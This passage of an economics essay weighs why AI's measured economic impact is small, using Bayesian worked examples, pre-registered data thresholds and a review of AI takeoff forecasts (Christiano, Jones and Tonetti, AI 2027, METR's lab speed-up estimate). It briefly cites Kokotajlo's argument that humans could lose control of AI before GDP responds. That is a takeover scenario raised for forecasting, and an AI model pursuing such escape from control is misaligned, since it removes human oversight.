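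Two other bills would draw on companies' own records. The Workforce Transparency Act would give federal agencies 180 days to set up a way to assemble public and private workforce data, according to FedScoop. A New York bill would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. In August, its supporters were still asking the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

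The Office of Rep. Tim Walberg, the AWARE Act's sponsor, argues that there is no consistent or timely way to measure how employers use AI. This is right about depth of use but a little unfair to the Census Bureau, which asks firms about AI every two weeks. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) notes that the Bureau also asks about AI in its Annual Business Survey, and that BLS has begun to include AI in its employment projections. Newsroom America's *BLS Sets November 2026 Release Schedule, Led by October Employment Situation* (2026) mentions that BLS's *Career Outlook* now covers occupations' exposure to "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. Researchers could use an official exposure rating to set their comparison groups before the 2027 results come out, though the rating won't measure AI's effects.

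### Where the predictions differ

The table combines the predictions for the five kinds of data. In each row, the last column marks the explanations that are hard to tell apart using that row alone.

| Data | Overstated capability | Insufficient reliability | Slow adoption | Gains the statistics miss | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity: TFP in exposed industries | No faster | Jumps, first where errors are cheap or easy to catch | Speeds up gradually, early adopters first | Little change until price indexes improve | Overstated capability and missed gains |
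| Earnings: margins at firms that buy AI | Flat | Flat, then leaders pull ahead suddenly | Flat or lower, then leaders pull ahead for a while | Flat, because customers get the gains | All four at first |
| Prices clients actually pay | Rise with wages | Fall first for low-stakes work | Fall after several rivals adopt | Already falling, unlike the official index | All but missed gains at first |
| Hiring: juniors in exposed jobs | No lasting fall | Falls first where errors are cheap or easy to catch | Falls firm by firm | Already low relative to finished work | All but overstated capability |
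| Use of AI | Trials, then cancellations | More delegation soon after a better model | Deepens with experience, even without a new model | Already heavy, with renewals | All four, if only the adoption rate is available |

The hiring row again assumes inelastic demand.

No row separates all four explanations, but some pairs of rows separate them better. Faster TFP growth in exposed industries would be evidence against both overstated capability and missed gains, but it would do little to show whether reliability or slow adoption had been the obstacle. The timing of use helps distinguish those two, and actual prices help distinguish overstated capability from missed gains.

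### A worked update

Suppose someone starts by giving each explanation a 25% chance of being the largest cause of AI's small measured impact. Later data then confirm that TFP growth in exposed industries has sped up by one percentage point. For each explanation:

new probability = old probability × chance of this result under the explanation ÷ sum of that product over all four

The chances below are illustrative. The result is least likely if AI can't do much of the work, and fairly unlikely if the official figures miss most gains.

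| Explanation | Before | Chance of this result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 6% |
| Insufficient reliability | 25% | 0.30 | 0.0750 | 33% |
| Slow adoption | 25% | 0.40 | 0.1000 | 44% |
| Gains the statistics miss | 25% | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 17% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.2250 | 100% |

Overstated capability drops from 25% to 6%, but the odds of slow adoption against insufficient reliability are still only 4 to 3.

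The opposite result would shift the probabilities much less. If TFP in exposed industries does not speed up, the chances of that result under the four explanations are one minus those in the table, or 0.95, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85. The four probabilities become 31%, 23%, 19% and 27%. The result was more likely than not under all four explanations, so it does little to separate them.

The timing of growth in AI use could help separate insufficient reliability from slow adoption. If Ramp followed the firms already paying for AI in December 2026, it might find that their use grew steadily through 2027, as slow adoption predicts, or mostly in bursts after model releases, as insufficient reliability predicts. The table starts from the probabilities after the TFP result and again uses illustrative chances.

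| Explanation | After TFP result | Chance of steady growth | After steady growth | Chance of bursts | After bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | 6% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.05 | 1% |
| Insufficient reliability | 33% | 0.15 | 16% | 0.50 | 64% |
| Slow adoption | 44% | 0.45 | 65% | 0.15 | 26% |
| Gains the statistics miss | 17% | 0.30 | 16% | 0.15 | 10% |

The chances in each row add up to less than one because the pattern could also be unclear. If growth is steady, the odds of slow adoption against insufficient reliability rise from 4:3 to 4:1. If it comes in bursts, the odds become 5:2 in favor of insufficient reliability.

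This calculation treats the two results as independent given each explanation. That seems reasonable, because corporate card records and industry accounts are separate data sources. But a boom could raise both AI use and productivity, which would make the second result less informative than the calculation implies.

### How the calculation goes wrong

The arithmetic is simple, and most mistakes come from the inputs. One mistake is to count the same evidence twice. BLS's productivity figures and the San Francisco Fed's TFP series both rely on BEA's output data, so an error in that data affects both. If someone in the example saw the same acceleration in both series and updated twice, the probability of slow adoption would rise to 58% instead of 44%, and that of overstated capability would fall to 1%, without any new information.

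People also react to figures that are too uncertain to mean much. Someone who took productivity growth above 2.5% as proof of AI's effect would have been convinced by the first estimate for late 2025 (2.8%) and would have had to change their mind when it was revised to 1.8%.

Even final figures are noisy. If the gap in growth between high- and low-exposure industries has a standard deviation of 4 points a quarter, as assumed earlier, its average over one year has a standard error of 2 points. Chance alone would then widen the gap by a point or more about 31% of the time. If we add a 30% chance of a false alarm under every explanation, the probabilities after the same TFP result are 18% for overstated capability, 28% for reliability, 32% for slow adoption and 22% for missed gains. These are not far from the starting probabilities, which is why the worked example assumes that later data confirm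 the acceleration.

Choosing the test after seeing the results makes false alarms much more likely. A researcher with four measures of AI exposure and three possible starting dates can make 12 comparisons. If each has an independent 10% chance of showing a large effect by luck, at least one will do so 72% of the time. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still much higher than 10%. Using the exposure groups that Soto and colleagues published in July 2026, before any full-year data for 2026 existed, would avoid part of this problem.

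The effects of the business cycle on productivity can also look like those of AI, and comparing industries doesn't entirely remove the problem. Soto and colleagues' low-exposure group includes construction and hospitality, which recessions tend to hit hard. If TFP fell there because building sites and hotels were half empty, the gap between high- and low-exposure industries would widen even if AI had no effect.

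The November 2026 jobs report is hard to interpret for similar reasons. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that payrolls fell slightly, yet unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Bank, attributes part of this to an aging workforce and lower immigration, which reduce the number of new jobs the country needs. So weak job growth is poor evidence that AI is replacing people.

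Employment in the insurance industry has fallen for 13 months in a row. AI could be the cause, since insurers do so much paperwork, but so could weak demand or mergers. Counts of settled claims would help distinguish these explanations, and so would data on whether the insurers that use AI most are cutting the most jobs.

Job openings have the same problem and are more erratic. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that they often move by hundreds of thousands from month to month, and that BLS sharply cut its first estimate for November 2025. An average over several months is safer to use than a single month's figure.

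Finally, someone who attributes the small impact to slow adoption can say every January that the gains are two years away, and never become less confident in that explanation. To prevent this, they have to state how likely gains are to appear each year if the explanation is right. Suppose the chance is 15% a year if adoption is slow and 2% if AI's capability is overstated, and the two explanations start out equally likely. The chance of five years without gains is then 44% under slow adoption (0.85⁵) and 90% under overstated capability (0.98⁵). Five such years would lower the probability of slow adoption from 50% to 33%, and ten would lower it to 19%.

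### Thresholds to write down now

These thresholds use data that should be available by the date given. They are judgments, and another reader might reasonably choose different numbers, but should choose them before the results come out.

| Date | What to check | Result that should change the odds |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2027 | Business customers who were already paying a newly listed AI supplier a year earlier | If both their spending and their use have fallen, overstated capability gains. If both have at least doubled, it loses |
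| August 31, 2027 | The shortfall in young workers' jobs in exposed occupations, 19% in June 2026 | At 23% or more in June 2027, overstated capability loses. At 15% or less, it gains |
| September 30, 2027 | BEA's annual update | If better price indexes raise average GDP growth since 2022 by 0.2 points a year or more, missed gains becomes more likely |
| November 30, 2027 | TFP growth in 2026 in finance and professional services, compared with Soto and colleagues' low-exposure group | If the gap is at least 3 points wider than its 2019–25 average, overstated capability loses |
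| January 31, 2028 | Use by firms that were already paying for AI in December 2026 | Steady growth favors slow adoption. If more than half of the growth comes within six weeks of major model releases, reliability gains |
| November 30, 2029 | The same industry gap, averaged over 2026–28 | If it is less than 1 point wider than in 2019–25, slow adoption loses |

The industry comparison omits the information sector to exclude the building of AI, and it should omit computer systems design for the same reason. The 3-point threshold is high because one year of data is noisy. With a standard error of 2 points, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more only about 7% of the time. A smaller rise in November 2027 would be worth noting, but any change in the judgment should wait for another year's data.

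The 2029 threshold sets a date for testing the slow-adoption explanation. Suppose a result below the threshold has an 80% chance if capability is overstated and a 40% chance if adoption is slow, since the lag might be longer than three years. That result would double the odds of overstated capability relative to slow adoption. A longer lag would still be possible, but anyone who expected one would have to start from the reduced odds of slow adoption.

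A recession would make the hiring and TFP results less useful. One rule is to halve the weight of both if unemployment rises to 4.5% or more, half a point above its November 2026 level. Halving the weight means taking the square root of the likelihood ratio, so a result that would have counted 4 to 1 counts only 2 to 1.

Some of the data may never appear. AI companies don't have to report spending by existing customers, and Ramp may not publish data on use in this form. A missing figure should not change the odds. Replacing it with whatever series is available would again mean choosing the test after the data are out.

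## Revising forecasts of AI takeoff

"Takeoff" can mean that AI does so much of AI research that each generation of systems helps build the next one faster, or that the whole economy starts to grow far faster than it ever has. A takeoff in AI research could happen inside a few companies without any hospital or bank changing how it works, but a takeoff in economic growth can't. AI's small measured impact is therefore better evidence about a takeoff in growth than about one in research.

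Tom Davidson's report *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, defines takeoff by what AI could do rather than by what firms use it for. Takeoff is the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could automate all of them. Davidson gives a 50% chance that this takes less than three years, assuming that AI as capable as people arrives by 2100. The chance falls to 30% if takeoff is measured from 20% to 100% of AI research instead. The chance is lower because Davidson expects AI research to be automated earlier than other work, so AI would already be speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20% of cognitive tasks across the economy.

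Trammell and Korinek review growth models and find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, but automating research alone might not.

### What each explanation means for the timing

| Main reason for the small impact | AI research speeding itself up | Fast economic growth | GDP as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | Later | Later | Fairly good |
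| Insufficient reliability | Quiet, then possibly sudden | Quiet, then possibly sudden | Short notice |
| Slow adoption | Little affected | Later | Late |
| Gains the statistics miss | Little affected | May have begun on a small scale | Poor at first |

If tests **overstate capability**, both kinds of takeoff will come later than forecast, because research, like other real work, is messier than the tests. A model that misreads what a client wants will probably also misjudge which experiment is worth running. But if the gap between performance on tests and in real work stays constant, the delay is only a year or two.

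If **insufficient reliability** is the cause, AI's impact can stay small for a long time and then rise fast, because errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes only 5% of 100-step jobs without an error, but at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, thinks something like this happened in late 2025. Programmers had dismissed AI agents as unreliable, and two months later many were handing them whole projects, because errors at each step had become rare enough that delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it.

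Better reliability can help a model with only some of the tasks it fails. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks of a length that a model completes half the time, the model always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at a third and never succeeds at the rest. Retrying and checking help only with the tasks at which it sometimes succeeds.

**Slow adoption** across the economy delays growth but hardly delays AI research, because AI labs start using their own models almost immediately. GDP growth could therefore look ordinary for years after AI research has sped up.

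**Measurement failure** makes GDP an unreliable signal only in the early stages of takeoff. The errors discussed so far come to a few tenths of a percentage point a year, which is enough to hide a small acceleration but not growth of 10%.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. As AI Impacts notes, the same should hold for an eight-year doubling and a two-year one. To double in n years, output has to grow each year by:

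annual growth = 2^(1 ÷ n) − 1

World output would grow 9% a year if it doubled in eight years, 19% if it doubled in four, 41% if it doubled in two and 100% if it doubled in one. It now grows about 3% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history.

Christiano expects takeoff to be slow in this sense. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he argues that weaker AI systems will have radically transformed the world before very powerful ones exist. This seems to imply that we would see takeoff coming in GDP, but possibly with little notice. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI is a perfect substitute for people and its output triples every year. The table shows this case with human output growing 2% a year. Year 0 is the start of the first one-year doubling.

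| Year | AI's share of output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| −4 | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| −3 | 4% | 4.6% |
| −2 | 10% | 9% |
| −1 | 25% | 22% |
| 0 | 49% | 51% |
| 1 | 74% | 100% |

Output slightly more than doubles between year −4 and year 0, so this path counts as a slow takeoff. But growth is still below 3% four years before the first one-year doubling begins. An economy with no visible gain from AI can therefore be on a path that passes Christiano's test for slow takeoff.

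Today's economy may not be on such a path. Anthropic's sales equal about 0.2% of US output, and they grew 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply them nearly fivefold in a year. But sales are not the same as AI's output, and rapid growth rarely lasts. In July, Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028 if it kept growing as it had that spring, and growth has already slowed well below that pace. Such a path also depends heavily on the assumption that AI can substitute perfectly for people.

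### Why growth may stay slow

The main economic argument against a sudden boom is that production depends on **weak links**, tasks that hold back everything else. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

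Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. If AI did tasks that make up a share s of the economy with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

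| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (s = 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, unlimited cognitive work raises output by only about 18%. Their argument depends heavily on this choice, as the last row shows.

They also simulate growth over time, with AI automating both production and research. If automation continues as it has across US business, growth in income per person reaches 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that second scenario, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

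AI's small measured impact helps to choose between these simulations. The computer-industry version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice what the US has had. So the economy as a whole isn't yet automating as fast as in that version, although it could begin to.

The paper's historical estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests, because Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

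Critics mostly accept the argument but dispute its timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that the remaining weak links will be automated sooner than Jones and Tonetti imagine. Jones doesn't rule out a large acceleration either, writing in the published version of the essay that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. In that version, Jones also discloses having taken a job at Anthropic after the paper was finished.

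Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but Jones thinks they could also make its dangers arrive sooner. Someone who used AI to disable one essential part of the financial system could do great damage even if AI had barely raised output, so low growth is poor evidence of low risk.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) and 401 members of the public. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that the economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.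 Yet the economists' median forecast for annual GDP growth was only 2.5%.

Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists' median forecast is annual growth of 3.5%. That would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than 2.5% growth would, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The economists were very unsure, with an 80% range for 2050 of 1% to 7%.

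The survey's wording rules out two of the four explanations. Karger and colleagues told respondents to count a capability only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person, and the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms used it. So doubts about capability or reliability can't explain why an economist forecasts 3.5% in the rapid scenario. Economists instead cited slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, an aging population and work that still depends on people.

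For the same reason, better AI should change these forecasts only a little. Suppose the economists raised their estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% but did not change their views about its economic effects. If we treat the medians as averages, their growth forecast would rise from 2.5% to about 2.9%. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist.

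Other published forecasts cover a much wider range:

| Forecast | Condition | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Economists' current beliefs | 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 3.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation continues as before | 2.5% per person by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Whole economy automates like computers | 9.6% per person by 2040 |
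| Anthropic | Modest, substantial and extreme change | 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% |
| Bayesian Investor | Earlier automation | At least 30% by 2040 |

The Anthropic figures come from the company's economic scenarios, as summarized in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026). The scenarios have no probabilities attached. In the modest one, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI.

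### A model with no reluctant firms

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model that users can run with their own assumptions. In the model, investment goes into computing power and better algorithms, which determine how many tasks AI can do, and the resulting extra output funds more investment.

*GATE* has almost no room for slow adoption. It models an economy run by a single planner, who tries to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over time and uses AI for a task whenever AI can do it and is worth using. The model leaves out delays from hesitant managers, regulators' objections and firms having to redesign their work. Displaced workers either move straight to other tasks or never work again. Construction can still delay growth, because building chips and other equipment quickly costs extra.

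Someone who wants *GATE* to match the weak growth of 2023 to 2026 therefore has to assume that AI needs more computing power than expected, or that automated tasks are poor substitutes for tasks that aren't automated. If slow adoption is the real cause, that adjustment is a mistake, because it delays when AI becomes capable, and only the date when firms use it should change.

*GATE*'s model can produce something like a reliability threshold. One setting controls how much more computing power AI needs to automate all tasks than to automate the first ones. If the difference is small, automation spreads quickly once it starts. In another setting, the planner learns from experience and invests less after disappointing results. *GATE* also leaves out AI's effect on research outside computing, which may make its growth forecasts too low, and shortages of training data, which may make them too high.

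### The forecast that ignores GDP

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a scenario called *AI 2027* in which AI automates its own research during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect roughly the same. All of them think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace the AI with the world's best human team. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

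Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues turn this into a single multiplier:

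speed-up due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Their own most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They projected it forward in several ways, and the central dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

None of these methods uses GDP or requires ordinary firms to adopt AI. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue as a possible guide to when coding would be automated, but they preferred to use how much AI speeds up the labs' own engineers.

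A lot depends on the METR estimate, which is important but uncertain evidence. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions are could put the 1.9 anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and the speed-up due to AI between about 1.1 and 2.5. The 80% is an explicit guess, and METR removed from its public report the evidence against another possible cause, faster growth in training compute. Most of the tests behind the score also have clear goals and checkable answers, so the score could be speeding up more than useful research is.

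### Does small impact argue against short timelines?

Christiano's view gives a good reason to think it does. If weaker AI transforms the world before powerful AI arrives, and the world hasn't been transformed, powerful AI is probably not close. The newsletter Second Thoughts made a related case using *AI 2027*'s own record. By the forecasters' estimate, AI was speeding up work at the labs by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The overall pace looked better, at about 65% of the scenario's, but that figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. (An AI Futures author replied that the labs' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, later raised the 65% to about 75%.)

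Kokotajlo has argued for years that GDP is the wrong thing to watch, because humans could lose control of AI before growth speeds up. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects describes steps toward this that don't depend on hospitals or banks using AI. AI first automates the engineering side of research. Even without its help, people would then need only a moderate time, perhaps five years, to build AI that can do all of AI research, and with its help they would need less.

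A third group accepts fast progress in AI and still expects ordinary growth for a while. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already happening but that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth would need several things at once:

- fast automation across the whole economy
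- continued heavy spending on the things AI makes cheap
- enough buyers and investment
- no ruinous cyberattacks
- explosive technological progress from automated research

Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033. The odds are four to one against such growth, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), so betting on it is profitable on average if its probability is above 20%. Moll and Imas could win even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027.

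The weakest part of Kokotajlo's position is the claim that labs can ignore the rest of the economy, because labs need customers' money to buy computing power. Wiblin estimates that the industry's 2026 data center spending, about $600 billion, has to bring in roughly $600 billion a year to earn a good return. If firms try AI and cancel, investors will eventually pay for fewer chips, and research will slow. Research could also be held back by the messier work left over once AI does the coding, which Wiblin notes could lag by many years.

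The weak point in the argument that small economic impact means powerful AI is far off is its assumption that useful AI spreads quickly. If firms take a decade to reorganize, the economy will look much the same whether powerful AI is two years away or twenty, so small impact is weak evidence about timing.

An example shows how far the evidence should move someone who is undecided. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that powerful AI is far off, a 25% chance that it is close and a large economic effect will come first, and a 25% chance that it is close and research will speed up first. Suppose also that the small impact seen so far had a 90% chance of occurring in the first case, 30% in the second and 80% in the third, and that METR's finding is twice as likely if powerful AI is close than if it is far off.

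| | Start | After small impact | After METR's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far off | 50% | 62% | 45% |
| Close, economy changes first | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| Close, research speeds up first | 25% | 28% | 40% |

Given the small impact, the chance that powerful AI is close falls from 50% to 38%. But if it is close, the chance that it will arrive without much economic warning rises from 50% to 73%. Christiano accepted this kind of reasoning in 2022, when discussing a bet with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He wrote that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. AI did reach gold-medal standard in 2025.

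People with fixed views may not revise their forecasts at all. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts debated whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The superforecasters lowered their probability from 5% to 2.5%, and the experts stayed at 25%. The article attributes this to weak arguments, which gave neither side much reason to abandon a lifetime of other evidence.

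Data since then have favored the experts on the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. That is a reason to trust superforecasters less on when AI will reach a given ability. It is little help in judging forecasts of what the economy will do afterwards, which nobody has been able to score yet.

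### What should move each forecast

Forecasts about AI research should respond mainly to evidence from inside the labs. Lifland and colleagues moved Kokotajlo's even-odds date earlier by about a year or more, based on an estimated speed-up of 1.7. If METR or another outside group re-estimated the speed-up at 1.2, they should undo most of that change. When they also assume a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, their model gives later dates than when they use the November figure alone, because such a low figure usually indicates slower growth.

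Their forecast will also be easy to check at the end of 2027. Suppose their model gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, and a slower model gives 10%. If none has arrived, the odds favoring their model over the slower one should fall by more than half (0.40 ÷ 0.90 = 0.44). The odds should fall less if there was a deliberate slowdown, since the forecast assumes there won't be one.

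Another mathematical breakthrough by AI should hardly change forecasts of economic growth, because economists already expect only one extra percentage point of growth from AI far better than today's. Forecasts should change more if there is evidence that weak links are disappearing, such as AI agents finishing messy projects without supervision, robots working in ordinary buildings, or sectors like health care and construction getting more done per hour.

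The larger an acceleration is, the sooner GDP would show it. Quarterly growth typically differs from trend by 2.5 points, so by the earlier formula, growth one point above trend takes about 25 quarters to confirm. The economists' rapid scenario could therefore be under way for six years before GDP confirmed it. Growth of 9% a year, which doubles output in eight years, would stand out within a quarter or two. On the path in the table above, growth reaches that pace only two years before output starts to double within a single year, so someone who waited for GDP data to confirm the acceleration would have about two years to act.
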